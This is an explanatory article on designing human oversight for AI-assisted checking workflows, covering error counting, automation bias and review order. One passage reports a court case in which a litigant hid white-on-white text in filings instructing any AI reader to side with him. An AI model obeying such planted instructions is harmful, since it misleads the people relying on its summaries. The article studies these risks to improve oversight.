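# Human oversight design in AI-assisted checking and verification workflows

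## What a checking workflow is and how its errors are counted

AI-assisted checking is the use of an AI system to look for errors in existing work, such as a news claim, a medical scan, a benefits record or a table of measurements. A checking workflow is the sequence of steps around that system, from when an item comes in to when someone passes it, corrects it or sends it back. In many workflows a person makes the final judgement, which is the decision that takes effect, and can accept, change or reject what the AI reports. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity, for which an organisation has to assign people to monitor the system's output and intervene when something is wrong. The test of their work is whether it makes harm less likely or less severe.

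### Checking for accuracy and checking for consistency

An accuracy check tests whether a claim is true. *PremiseCheck* (2026), which describes a system for fact-checking peer reviews, gives the example of a reviewer who complained that a paper contained no summary of its takeaways. The system compared the complaint with the paper and gave the complaint a probability of 0.04, and the paper's authors replied that each experiment section ends with a summary. Such a system raises a flag, which is a report that an item may contain an error, and a person then looks at the flagged comment.

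Most automated claim-checking has two parts. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) describes a retriever, which picks the most relevant documents from a body of evidence, and a verifier, which then labels the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Fact-checking for the public needs more steps. The pipeline in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) first finds claims worth checking and looks up whether anyone has checked them before. It then gathers evidence, gives a verdict and writes a short explanation.

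A consistency check tests whether two records agree. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) proposes one for SNAP, the US programme that helps low-income households buy food. An applicant hands in a pay stub and a caseworker types the wages into the system. Before the state pays any benefits, a language model compares the documents, the caseworker's entries and the benefit calculation, and flags any mismatches. An experienced reviewer looks at each flag. If the error is real, the case goes back to the caseworker for correction; if not, the reviewer dismisses the flag.

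Consistency is the narrower test. When two records disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which, and records that agree may both be wrong. The SNAP design could not flag wages from a job that the applicant never disclosed, because nothing in the file would conflict with the omission. Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026), in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, face a related problem in building a database of material properties from published papers, because later papers copy errors from earlier ones and several sources can agree on a wrong number. They therefore also test values against physical law. For instance, a battery material cannot store more charge than its chemistry allows. Many working systems combine the two tasks in this way.

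### Four ways to arrange the person and the AI

In an **AI-first workflow**, the person sees the AI's output before forming a judgement. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a review that sorts experiments by when the person and the AI act, lists "one-step workflow" and "concurrent paradigm" as other names for this workflow, because the problem and the AI's answer appear together. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) describes the breast screening version as an overlay of AI marks that radiologists see on the image during their routine reading. Because the person has already seen the AI's answer, automation bias can affect the final judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output and discount evidence against it.

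In a **human-first workflow**, the person records a judgement before seeing the AI's output, or before the AI checks the work. Some versions then show the AI's answer every time and let the person revise. Others send only certain disagreements back for human review. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the second kind, run in a Scottish screening service. Human readers completed their usual double reading without the AI's opinion. The service released that opinion only where the AI suggested calling a woman back for tests and the readers had not, and people then reviewed those scans again. The final judgement is the later human decision if there is one, and otherwise the original decision.

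In **parallel checking**, the person and the AI judge the same item without seeing each other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise the item goes to arbitration, a further judgement that settles the matter. Sossavi and colleagues describe screening workflows in which the AI replaces one of two radiologists and another specialist arbitrates. The arbiter makes the final judgement on disputed scans, and the first radiologist's answer takes effect on the rest. One variant drops the arbiter and recalls the woman if either the AI or the radiologist finds the scan abnormal. Nobody in that variant can reject an AI recall, so no human makes the final judgement on those scans, even though a radiologist has read them all.

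Under **routing**, a rule determines which items the AI handles alone and which go to a person. A screening programme may let the AI clear the lowest-risk scans without a human reading, and some designs also let it recall patients with the highest-risk scans. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of online content moderation, where a model usually detects plainly prohibited material and people judge the ambiguous posts. People make the final judgement only on the items the rule sends them. For the rest, the AI's output is the decision, and people exercise control by choosing the rule.

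Terms vary between fields. Nalisnick and colleagues sort human-AI teams into assistance, combination and delegation. In their terms, AI-first and human-first workflows are both assistance, parallel checking is a form of combination, and routing is delegation. Real systems also use these arrangements together. The SNAP reviewer works AI-first, but only on the discrepancies that a routing rule has flagged. The following example uses this very common setup.

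### Counting errors in 10,000 records

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI to check 10,000 case records, of which 200 contain an error. The base rate, the share of items that contain an error, is 2%.

The AI's sensitivity, the share of real errors it catches, is 90%, so it catches 180 of the 200 errors and misses 20. Its specificity, the share of correct records it passes, is 95%, so it passes 9,310 of the 9,800 correct records and raises false alarms on the other 490.

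| | AI raises a flag | AI clears the record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record contains an error | 180 | 20 (misses) | 200 |
| Record is correct | 490 (false alarms) | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The reviewer works through the 670 flags in the first column, of which 180 (27%) are right. Statisticians call this percentage the positive predictive value. It is easy to confuse with sensitivity, the share of errors the AI catches, which is 90% here. Someone who took 90% as the chance that a flag is right would overestimate that chance by a factor of more than three.

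The gap comes from the base rate. According to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, sensitivity and specificity are generally considered stable for a given test, while predictive values change with how common the condition is. If only 20 of the 10,000 records contained an error, the same AI would raise 18 correct flags and 499 false alarms, so about 3% of its flags would be right. With 2,000 errors, the figure would be 82%. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) repeats a similar illustration from Germany's public health institute. When a rapid coronavirus test has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, 2% of its positive results are correct if 5 people in 10,000 carry the virus, and 81.6% are correct if 1,000 do. An office that buys a checking tool based on a trial with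 many planted errors should expect a much lower share of correct flags in ordinary work.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason. The AI in the example is right on 9,490 records, or 94.9%. A program that cleared every record would catch nothing, yet its accuracy would be 98%.

Raising sensitivity usually lowers specificity, because both depend on the threshold for how suspicious a record has to look before the AI flags it. The system that de Vries and colleagues used had four preset thresholds, ranging from the highest specificity to the highest sensitivity. Suppose the benefits office lowers its threshold and gets 95% sensitivity at 90% specificity. The AI now misses 10 errors instead of 20, but false alarms double to 980, and the reviewer faces 1,170 flags. Whether catching 10 more errors is worth 490 more false alarms depends on the cost of an error and of a reviewer's time,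 which sensitivity and specificity don't measure.

Many systems also attach a confidence to each flag. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If the AI marks 100 flags as 80% likely to be errors, and about 80 of them are, it is calibrated at that level. To be calibrated, an AI that gave all 670 flags the same confidence would have to state 27%.

Calibration alone does not make a checker useful. Nalisnick and colleagues define a checker as calibrated if, within each group of items, its stated probability of error equals the true share of errors. In the weakest case, all the items form one group. An AI that reported a 2% chance of error for every one of the 10,000 records would then be perfectly calibrated but would not help the office find the 200 with errors. A score calibrated on finer groups gives more information about which records to open.

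### What a reviewer of flags can and cannot recover

A person then reviews only the flags and confirms 90% of the true ones. Of the 180 real errors flagged, the reviewer confirms 162, which the office fixes, and wrongly dismisses 18. Another 20 were never flagged, so 38 errors remain even though each of the two checkers catches 90% of the errors put in front of it.

The workflow's sensitivity is the product of two shares: the errors that the AI flags, and the flagged errors that the person confirms.

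0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81

The second factor can never exceed 1, so the workflow can never catch a larger share of errors than the AI does. A flawless reviewer would fix 180 errors and leave the 20 that the AI never flagged. More training, more time per flag or a clearer screen can only reduce the 18 flagged errors that the reviewer misses.

This ceiling results from the arrangement and would apply to any reviewer. Someone who read all 10,000 records before the AI ran would have a chance to catch those 20 errors, but would have to read 9,330 more records. The office could also sample the cleared records, but only about one in 467 contains an error, so a random sample of 500 would turn up about one error on average.

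Reviewers can add errors too. If this reviewer accepts a tenth of the false alarms, they introduce errors into 49 correct records, leaving the office with 87 faulty records instead of 38. Accepting those 49 false alarms is over-reliance on the AI, and dismissing the 18 true flags is under-reliance.

An override is a final judgement that differs from the AI's output. On these figures, the reviewer overrides 459 flags, 441 rightly and 18 wrongly. Anyone who did not know that most flags were false would take the 69% override rate as a sign of distrust in the AI. All the overrides turn flags into passes, because a reviewer of flags has no opportunity to change a pass.

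These counts apply to any checking task in which each item either contains an error or does not, and someone can eventually establish which. But a fact-checking system that answers "not enough information" has neither flagged nor cleared the claim, so the people running it must choose how to count that answer. Case files can also hold several errors at once, which makes sensitivity per record different from sensitivity per error. Chohlas-Wood assumes that a successful review corrects only the flagged error.

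### What a designer has to settle

Anyone building such a workflow must decide on order, selection, display, measurement and responsibility. Order is whether the reviewer forms a view before or after seeing the AI's. Selection is which of the 10,000 records a person opens, and whether any cleared ones are among them. It also includes prioritizing flags, since an office with time for only 300 of the 670 needs a rule for which to review first.

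Display covers what the reviewer sees with the flag. This could be a bare warning or, as in the SNAP design, the specific discrepancy with the information needed to check it. *Peerify* (2026) presents another system for verifying claims in peer reviews. The system returns each claim with the manuscript passages behind its label, so that an editor can confirm or overturn the label without searching the paper. Gaube and colleagues ask whether the right information is available to the overseer, and whether the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. A display can fail at any of these points. The overseer also needs the authority and means to act on what it shows.

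The office's own log would contain 670 flags and the reviewer's response to each, but it would not identify the 20 missed errors or the 18 wrongly dismissed ones as errors. Finding them requires a separate check, such as SNAP's quality control system, in which states draw a random sample of households every month and auditors re-examine the files and interview the participants again.

The office also has to decide who answers for the 38 errors. EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor, warns that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, observe that when a job candidate asks why they were rejected, the question is about a whole process rather than an algorithm. The same is true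 when a household asks why it received the wrong benefit. The reviewer can explain the 18 flags dismissed in error but never saw the other 20 records. The office has to name someone else in advance to answer for those, perhaps whoever set the AI's threshold or decided that people would look only at flags.

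## The AI goes first and a person reviews its output

The reviewer in the benefits office opens a record only after the AI has flagged it, so each judgement starts from the AI's answer. The order is the same when an AI summarises an article, copies figures from a research paper into a table or proposes a grade, and a person checks the result against the source before it goes out. Organisations choose this order because correcting a draft usually takes less time than producing one. Its safety depends on how many of the AI's mistakes the person finds, and experiments since the 1990s have shown that people who see a wrong answer first often leave it uncorrected.

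### From the AI's output to the released version

Norwegian newsrooms use this workflow every day. *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes three news organisations, two of which help to fund the research centre that Trattner directs. VG, the country's largest newspaper, publishes about 200 new articles a day, and an AI model suggests a headline, search terms and similar details for each one. A second model checks the suggestions before a journalist sees them, and in October 2026 it rejected about one in six across all the newsrooms that use the system. The journalist then checks the remaining suggestions, and in some newsrooms an editor does as well. At Bergens Tidende, a regional daily with the same owner, reporters write the stories and an AI writes a short version of each, which the reporter and then an editor check.

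That reporter has the full story at hand, knows what the summary should contain and can change the summary. Reviewers elsewhere often lack one of these advantages. In *If your AI risk register says ‘human review’, send it back*, Hopkins draws on a career in UK policing and investigations to argue that "human review" can mean at least three different safeguards: the reviewer can see what matters, has a proper way to verify it, or has some assurance that the organisation will use the version they approved. Risk register entries rarely specify which of these is in place.

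To verify an AI's output, a reviewer needs a source that the AI did not produce. Hopkins describes *Arbuckle v Tanner*, a case in which AI-generated court transcripts carried the name, registration number and signature of a real transcriber who had neither transcribed nor certified them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted the transcriber. Rereading the AI-generated transcripts would not have helped the lawyers much, because they looked authentic.

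The person and the AI can also receive different information from the same file. In *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, a litigant hid white text on a white background in court filings. Most of it was instructions for any AI system reading the filings to agree with his position. The court was not using AI to decide the matter, so the trick had no effect. But a clerk checking an AI summary against the visible page would not have seen the instructions that shaped it.

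The reviewer also needs enough time to make the comparison. A reviewer can read a summary and notice a clumsy sentence or an absurd figure in a few seconds, but has to look up a plausible figure to find out that it differs from the source. Hopkins imagines a tool that saves ten minutes of drafting, after which an experienced colleague spends fifteen minutes validating references, correcting errors and making sure that the right version goes out.

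A reviewer can correct the AI's output and then submit the wrong version. In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (Florida Fourth District Court of Appeal, 2026), a lawyer said that AI software normally researches and drafts his documents, and that he then verifies every citation and revises the text. He said he had done this and removed the fake citations, but had then made his final edits in the wrong version and filed the AI's first draft. That draft cited a case that does not exist, along with real cases that did not support its argument. The judges treated his account as an allegation and referred him to the Florida Bar.

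The lawyer promised to confirm in future that he was filing the correct draft, which adds another check by the same person. Hopkins would instead tie each approval to a specific version, so any later change becomes visible. An office could enforce this by having its filing system accept only the file the reviewer approved and send any edited copy back for review.

### Errors of omission and errors of commission

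Research on automation bias began in aviation. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment with a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions, and others worked without one. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the people who had it were worse at monitoring. They missed events because the computer had not flagged them (errors of omission) and followed its recommendations even though accurate instruments contradicted it (errors of commission).

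In the benefits office, the 20 errors that the AI never flagged lead to omissions, and the 49 correct records that a reviewer spoils by accepting false alarms are commissions. Closer attention would have helped the participants in the flight task, who could have seen the missed events on their instruments, but it would not help the benefits reviewer find the 20 errors, because the reviewer never opens those records.

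When an AI writes a draft, it can also leave something out. The Florida lawyer gave the court the revised petition that he said he had meant to file. The judges found that it, too, failed to mention the controlling law, under which they had lacked jurisdiction over such petitions since at least 1979. Checking each citation covers only the cases the AI included. To find the ones it left out, the lawyer would have had to research the question separately, which was part of the work the AI was supposed to save.

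When a reviewer accepts an AI error, the approval log doesn't show whether the cause was lapsed attention or bias. An inattentive reviewer may approve a summary without opening the source, while a biased one may give the AI's answer too much weight and side with it even after seeing that the source conflicts. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called poor monitoring of an automated system "complacency" and said it arises mostly when other tasks compete for the person's attention. They distinguished it from automation bias but argued that the two overlap, since a person who trusts a recommendation may also stop looking for evidence against it. They found both problems in experts as well as novices.

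Medical researchers took up the question as computerised decision support spread through hospitals. In a 2012 systematic review covering health care and other fields, Kate Goddard and colleagues concluded that people who received wrong advice were more likely to make a wrong decision than people who received no advice. Some clinicians had abandoned their own correct answers after seeing the computer's wrong ones.

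*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) explains why competent reviewers accept wrong suggestions by drawing on survey research, where one coder often checks another's work with the first answer in view. People try to save mental effort, so they accept a suggestion without evaluating it fully. They also rely on shortcuts such as a first impression of how good the source is, and they are less critical of sources they like or believe competent. And because they expect a system to follow some logic, a mistaken answer seems to have a reason behind it. These tendencies pull every reviewer towards the same wrong answer, whereas slips of attention would produce scattered mistakes. The paper cites earlier work in which errors were more systematic among people who had seen machine suggestions than among people working alone. Agreement between two reviewers who saw the same suggestion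 is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

### How often people accept a wrong answer

To measure automation bias, a researcher has to know what the person would have answered without the AI. Many experiments only approximate this. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a breast imaging simulation with trainee radiologists and counts any answer that matches the AI's incorrect suggestion as automation bias. That count includes mistakes the trainees would have made without the AI.

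The best-known figures come from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. Radiologists at every level of experience were far less accurate when the suggestion was wrong.

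The experiment compares two different groups of images, so some of the drop may come from one group being harder to read. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) makes a more direct comparison because nine readers each assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI sometimes marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) where there was none. The last two columns below show how often readers rated those scans as unremarkable.

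| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience protected readers in both experiments, though by different amounts. False findings had no visible effect on the most experienced readers of brain scans, but each percentage in that experiment rests on only 30 readings, so it could easily have missed a small effect. The most experienced mammogram readers still got more than half of the wrongly labelled images wrong. Dratsch told RSNA, the North American radiology society, that the effect on these readers had surprised the team.

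Neither experiment gives a rate that a hospital should expect, because suggestions were wrong for 30% of the mammograms in the main set and the readers knew they were in a study. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) judges that the evidence of harm from reliance on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, which do not establish how large or lasting the effect is. Sánchez also cites a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians despite their training in AI literacy.

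Reading an image also means weighing one impression against another. In much document checking, reviewers can look up the answer, so they might be expected to defer less to the AI. Beck and colleagues tested this kind of task on 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and marked the value as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the suggested values themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on similar tables.

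The researchers randomly varied three conditions. The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong, to test whether an early impression would last. Some workers who rejected a value had to type in the correct one. Half the workers could earn a £0.75 bonus on top of their £1.95 pay if they were among the most accurate 10%. The researchers scored the last seven tables, where four of the suggestions were wrong.

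Neither the early impression nor the bonus made a meaningful difference. The bonus was small and only one worker in ten could win it, so a better incentive might still work. But the workers may already have been doing their best, in which case a better incentive would not make them much more accurate.

Workers who had to type a correction rejected fewer suggestions, so they let more errors through but also replaced fewer correct values with wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. This result should not reassure designers much, because in ordinary work, where most suggestions are right, a form that discouraged people from rejecting suggestions would tend to raise overall accuracy while letting more of the real errors through.

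The workers' attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, the researchers surveyed 1,230 of the participants about AI and automation. People with favourable views missed more errors and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct values. The researchers suggest that organisations measure these attitudes and choose a varied group of reviewers.

The mix of items favoured the sceptics, though. Four of the seven suggestions were wrong, so rejecting everything would score 57% and accepting everything would score 43%. If only 2% of suggestions were wrong, accepting everything would score 98%. Sceptics would probably still find more of the errors, but their needless corrections could outnumber the errors they caught. An office that wanted to select reviewers by attitude would first need to know how often its AI is wrong.

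The type of error made the largest difference. Workers caught 82% of the errors that resembled typing mistakes, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those where the AI had taken a real number from the wrong year or category. They caught 31% of the errors that could be spotted only by understanding the accounting rules. In another table, the AI's suggestion was correct but looked wrong to anyone who did not know a technical distinction, and only 21% of workers handled it correctly. Deference to the AI cannot explain that result, because the AI was right. Many of these workers lacked the knowledge to judge the answer, so paying closer attention or trusting the AI less would not have solved the problem.

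The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot show how many of the missed errors the AI caused. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) comes closer to isolating the AI's influence by changing only the stated source of a grade. In the study, 1,339 teachers in Greece saw a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10. Some read that a colleague had given the grade, and others that an AI had. The exercise had five answers, each already marked as right or wrong. In the harsh version, four were right, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, one was right, so the fair grade was 2. Each teacher then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

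When the grade was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from a colleague ended up 1.39 points from the fair grade on average, compared with 1.59 points for those who believed it came from an AI. That is a difference of 0.20 points, or about 14%. The widely reported figure of 22% comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the teachers and gives a gap of 0.30 points. When the grade was too lenient, its supposed source made no statistically significant difference.

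The experiment measured how far teachers' final grades were from the fair grade, although Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the university's account of the research, describes the result as a lower likelihood of correction. The label had a modest effect on that distance compared with the suggested grade itself. The suggested grade was three points too low, and teachers removed only about half of that error on average, whoever they thought had made it. Much of what looks like deference to AI may be anchoring on the first answer seen, which would also happen with a human colleague's grade.

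These teachers had the evidence in front of them and only one exercise to grade, so fatigue and divided attention are unlikely causes. Goulas and colleagues find that perceptions of the AI's ability and responsibility account for more than half of its extra effect in the harsh case. In the Monash article, Megalokonomou interprets this as people reading strictness in an AI as competence. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that teachers on average rated the AI grader less favourably than the human one. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so they may have been justifying that choice.

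Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those most confident with technology deferred most to the harsh AI grade. Beck and colleagues also found that workers under 35 missed more errors than older ones. Familiarity with technology is therefore a poor reason to choose someone to check AI output. The Monash researchers are developing training that shows teachers how and when their judgement is likely to go wrong, because they think a general warning about AI errors is not enough.

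People sometimes rely on AI too little. In an experiment with professional radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*) found that the radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that access to the predictions did not improve their performance on average. Experiments built around wrong suggestions mostly reveal over-reliance, because the right response to each suggestion is to reject it. A reviewer who learned from such tests to distrust the AI would do better on its errors but worse on its correct answers, so the net effect would depend on how often the AI was wrong.

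One possible response is cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they see or accept the AI's answer. This takes up some of the time that an AI-first workflow saves, so its value depends partly on how much time the workflow saves.

### What the human check saves and what it costs

Medical researchers have measured the saving in systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question. Reviewers have to copy each study's details and results into standard tables, which is slow and leads to many mistakes. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared having versions of Anthropic's Claude extract the data and a person verify them with having people do all the work, within six reviews already under way. Adjudicators who did not know which method had produced which data then judged 9,341 items from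 63 studies.

The AI-first workflow was slightly more accurate than the one without AI, at 91.0% against 89.0%. Major errors, which could lead to a wrong conclusion, occurred in 2.5% of items with AI and 2.7% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI-first workflow also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The models used, which ranged from Claude 2.1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder for a reviewer to spot.

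*Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2025), a presentation of the same research, breaks the errors down by type. Missing data was the most common problem in both workflows, affecting 5.5% of items with AI and 6.5% without. Omissions were therefore no more common with AI, even though a reviewer checking what the AI wrote can overlook what it left out. Fabricated data was more common with AI, at 0.8% of items (roughly 75) compared with 0.5% (roughly 47) without. All the fabricated items in the AI workflow had got past a human verifier who was supposed to compare them with the paper.

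The time saved varied a great deal between reviews. In a review of healthy lifestyle interventions, the median extraction time fell from 184 minutes per study to 106. In a review of nerve blocks for pain after surgery, it rose from 60 minutes to 85. The nerve block studies were already the quickest to extract by hand, so the AI had less time to save.

People commonly verified each other's data extraction long before language models. Gartlehner cites earlier research in which error rates were 34% to 36% when one person extracted the data, 16% to 24% when a second person verified them, and 14% to 16% when two people extracted independently. In the 2025 comparison, the AI replaced one person in such a pair. The study had no workflow in which the AI's output went unchecked, so its accuracy figures alone do not show how much the verifier contributed.

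Other evaluations have had mixed results. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* reports that extraction took less than 14 minutes per study, including human review, which was 22 minutes faster than extraction by people. The AI agreed with human extraction on about 90% of items. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (2026), a case study in health economics, reports a mean accuracy of 72.9%, with errors in every study. A quarter of the cost figures were incorrect. A reviewer of that output would have to check every number and correct many of them, so time savings in one subject may not carry over to another.

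Extraction suits this workflow because a reviewer can find each answer in a document. Assessing whether published social science results can be reproduced requires more investigation. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) found that people working with AI did better at this task than AI-led teams, but no better than people working without AI.

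Having AI do a task and then reviewing its output can take longer than working without AI. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded 48 professionals doing 16 computer tasks, such as analysing data or designing a web page, using any tools they liked. Those who used AI for a single step worked 24.3% faster than those who used none. Those who had AI do the whole task worked 17.7% slower, because they spent their time reviewing and debugging its output.

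The slowdown is weak evidence on its own because it rests on about three people. About a quarter of the 48 workers used AI, and a quarter of those had it do the whole task. They chose to work that way, and the paper suggests that workers with less expertise may have been more likely to hand over everything. Such workers would also take longer to check the result. Still, the explanation is plausible. Someone who receives a finished product has to reconstruct how the AI arrived at it, whereas doing most of the task yourself tells you what the remaining step should produce.

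The Norwegian newsrooms show the favourable side of the same pattern. An editor at Bergens Tidende told Trattner that writing a short version by hand takes a reporter three to five minutes. Checking the AI's version takes between a few seconds and two minutes, and about one in ten needs a fix. Suppose that every check took the full two minutes and every fix meant rewriting the text in five. The average would then be:

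2 + (0.10 × 5) = 2.5 minutes

That is still faster than writing it by hand. The editor's review adds another minute or two, which would bring the total to between 3.5 and 4.5 minutes and could cancel the saving. The saving remains if an editor would have reviewed a version written without AI anyway. These figures are all the editor's estimates, and none of the three organisations had measured how long a check takes.

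The newspaper's errors were also mild. The editor described clumsy grammar and summaries that missed the reporter's main point, but said invented facts "almost never" appeared. A colleague at the parent company told Trattner that hallucinations (invented statements) are "surprisingly common" in AI-generated content generally. Trattner thinks both may be right, because summarising a finished article is a narrow task and the reporter who checks the summary knows the material. Trattner also cites a survey in which 3,200 employees at large companies reported that rework took up nearly 40% of the time AI saved them. Unlike the reporters, office workers often have to check documents on matters they have not worked on.

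Reporters can check the AI's summary quickly because they reported the story and know from memory what the summary should say. If Bergens Tidende also let an AI write the stories, reporters wouldn't have that knowledge. They would have to check the summary against the interviews and documents behind the story, and the estimate of a few seconds to two minutes would no longer apply.

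## A person judges first and the AI checks afterwards

In a human-first workflow, a person finishes the task and records a decision before the AI looks for errors. If the AI finds a possible error, it sends an alert, and the person keeps or changes the decision. The person answering the alert already knows the item, much as the reporters at Bergens Tidende know their own stories. Developers often call an AI in this position a safety net or a second reader.

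### How a late alert works

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety net that radiologists used in PRAIM, a study in Germany's breast screening programme. A radiologist reads the scan and enters a result. If the result is normal but the AI rates the scan as highly suspicious, the software shows an alert and marks the suspicious area. The radiologist can reject the alert, or accept it and send the scan to a conference of several radiologists, who decide whether to call the woman back for tests. If the radiologist already suspects cancer, no alert appears.

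The radiologist commits to an answer before the alert appears, so the alert cannot anchor the first reading. The organisation also gets a record of what each person decided without the AI, which an AI-first workflow does not produce. The organisation can compare that decision with the final one, measure what the AI added and notice if people's own accuracy falls. The order of the two steps can also affect which legal duties apply to the system.

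A person's judgement after seeing the AI's check is less independent than their first. A person who receives a wrong alert can still abandon a correct answer, as some clinicians did in the studies that Goddard and colleagues reviewed.

A late check saves little labour because the person has already done the full task and must also answer alerts. In PRAIM, the median reading time was 99 seconds for scans that triggered the safety net and 30 seconds for scans the AI did not classify, though the first group was probably harder to read anyway. An organisation can still benefit if the AI replaces a second human checker or if errors are expensive to fix later.

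An alert also has to arrive before the decision takes effect. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, dealt with this when it built AI Consult, a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps to the patient and was uncomfortable taking them back.

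Penda therefore had the tool check each part of the electronic record as soon as the clinician moved on to the next. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can open, and a red pop-up requires the clinician to acknowledge it before continuing. This timing makes the clinician's judgment somewhat less independent of the AI, because an alert about the patient's history arrives before the clinician has settled on a diagnosis and may influence the diagnosis that the AI checks next.

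### Why most late alerts are wrong

Suppose a caseworker in the benefits office reads all 10,000 records and fixes 160 of the 200 errors without introducing new ones. The AI from the earlier example, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, then checks the records. It finds 36 of the remaining 40 errors. It also raises about 490 false alarms on records that were correct from the start, and another 8 on records the caseworker fixed.

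36 ÷ (36 + 498) = 0.067

About 7% of the alerts are right, compared with 27% when the AI went first. The AI is the same, but the caseworker has cut the base rate from 2% to 0.4%. A more careful caseworker would lower the share of correct alerts even further.

The figure of 36 is based on the assumption that the AI's misses are independent of the caseworker's, so that the AI catches 90% of the errors the caseworker missed, as it does of all errors. If the same errors are hard for both, it will find fewer. In the worst case, all 20 errors that the AI misses are among the 40 that the caseworker missed. The AI would then find only 20, and about 4% of its alerts would be correct.

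The next table assumes that the caseworker handles late alerts as the reviewer handled flags in the earlier example, accepting 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones.

| | Person alone | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records the person reads | 10,000 | 670 | 10,000, then 534 again |
| Alerts that are right | none sent | 27% | 7% |
| Original errors left | 40 | 38 | 8 |
| Correct records spoiled | 0 | 49 | 50 |
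| Faulty records at the end | 40 | 87 | 58 |

The late check removes 32 of the 40 errors that the caseworker left, but the office ends up with more faulty records than it would have without the AI. To avoid this increase, the caseworker would have to accept at most 32 of the 498 false alarms, or about 6%. That rate may be realistic for someone who has just read the record and knows why the entry is correct. But a person who sees 14 wrong alerts for every right one may also start to dismiss the right ones.

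PRAIM's developers limited false alarms by setting a high threshold, so that about 1.5% of scans would trigger the safety net. The AI software showed 2,233 alerts among the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used it. Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts and accepted 1,077. Of the accepted alerts, 541 led to a recall, and 204 of the recalled women had cancer. About 9% of the alerts shown led to a cancer diagnosis.

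Accepting a wrong alert did fairly little harm in PRAIM, because other radiologists reviewed the scan before anyone called the woman back. In the benefits office, accepting one changes what a household receives. The office could copy the German design by having a second caseworker confirm any change that follows an alert.

Eisemann and colleagues could not tell how many of the rejected alerts were right, because that would take two to three years of follow-up. The value of the accepted alerts is also uncertain. Of the 204 cancers, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become invasive, so some of these women may have had treatment they did not need. Other kinds of checking have a milder version of this problem, since the errors that a competent first check misses may be the ones that matter least.

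### Whether the final work improves

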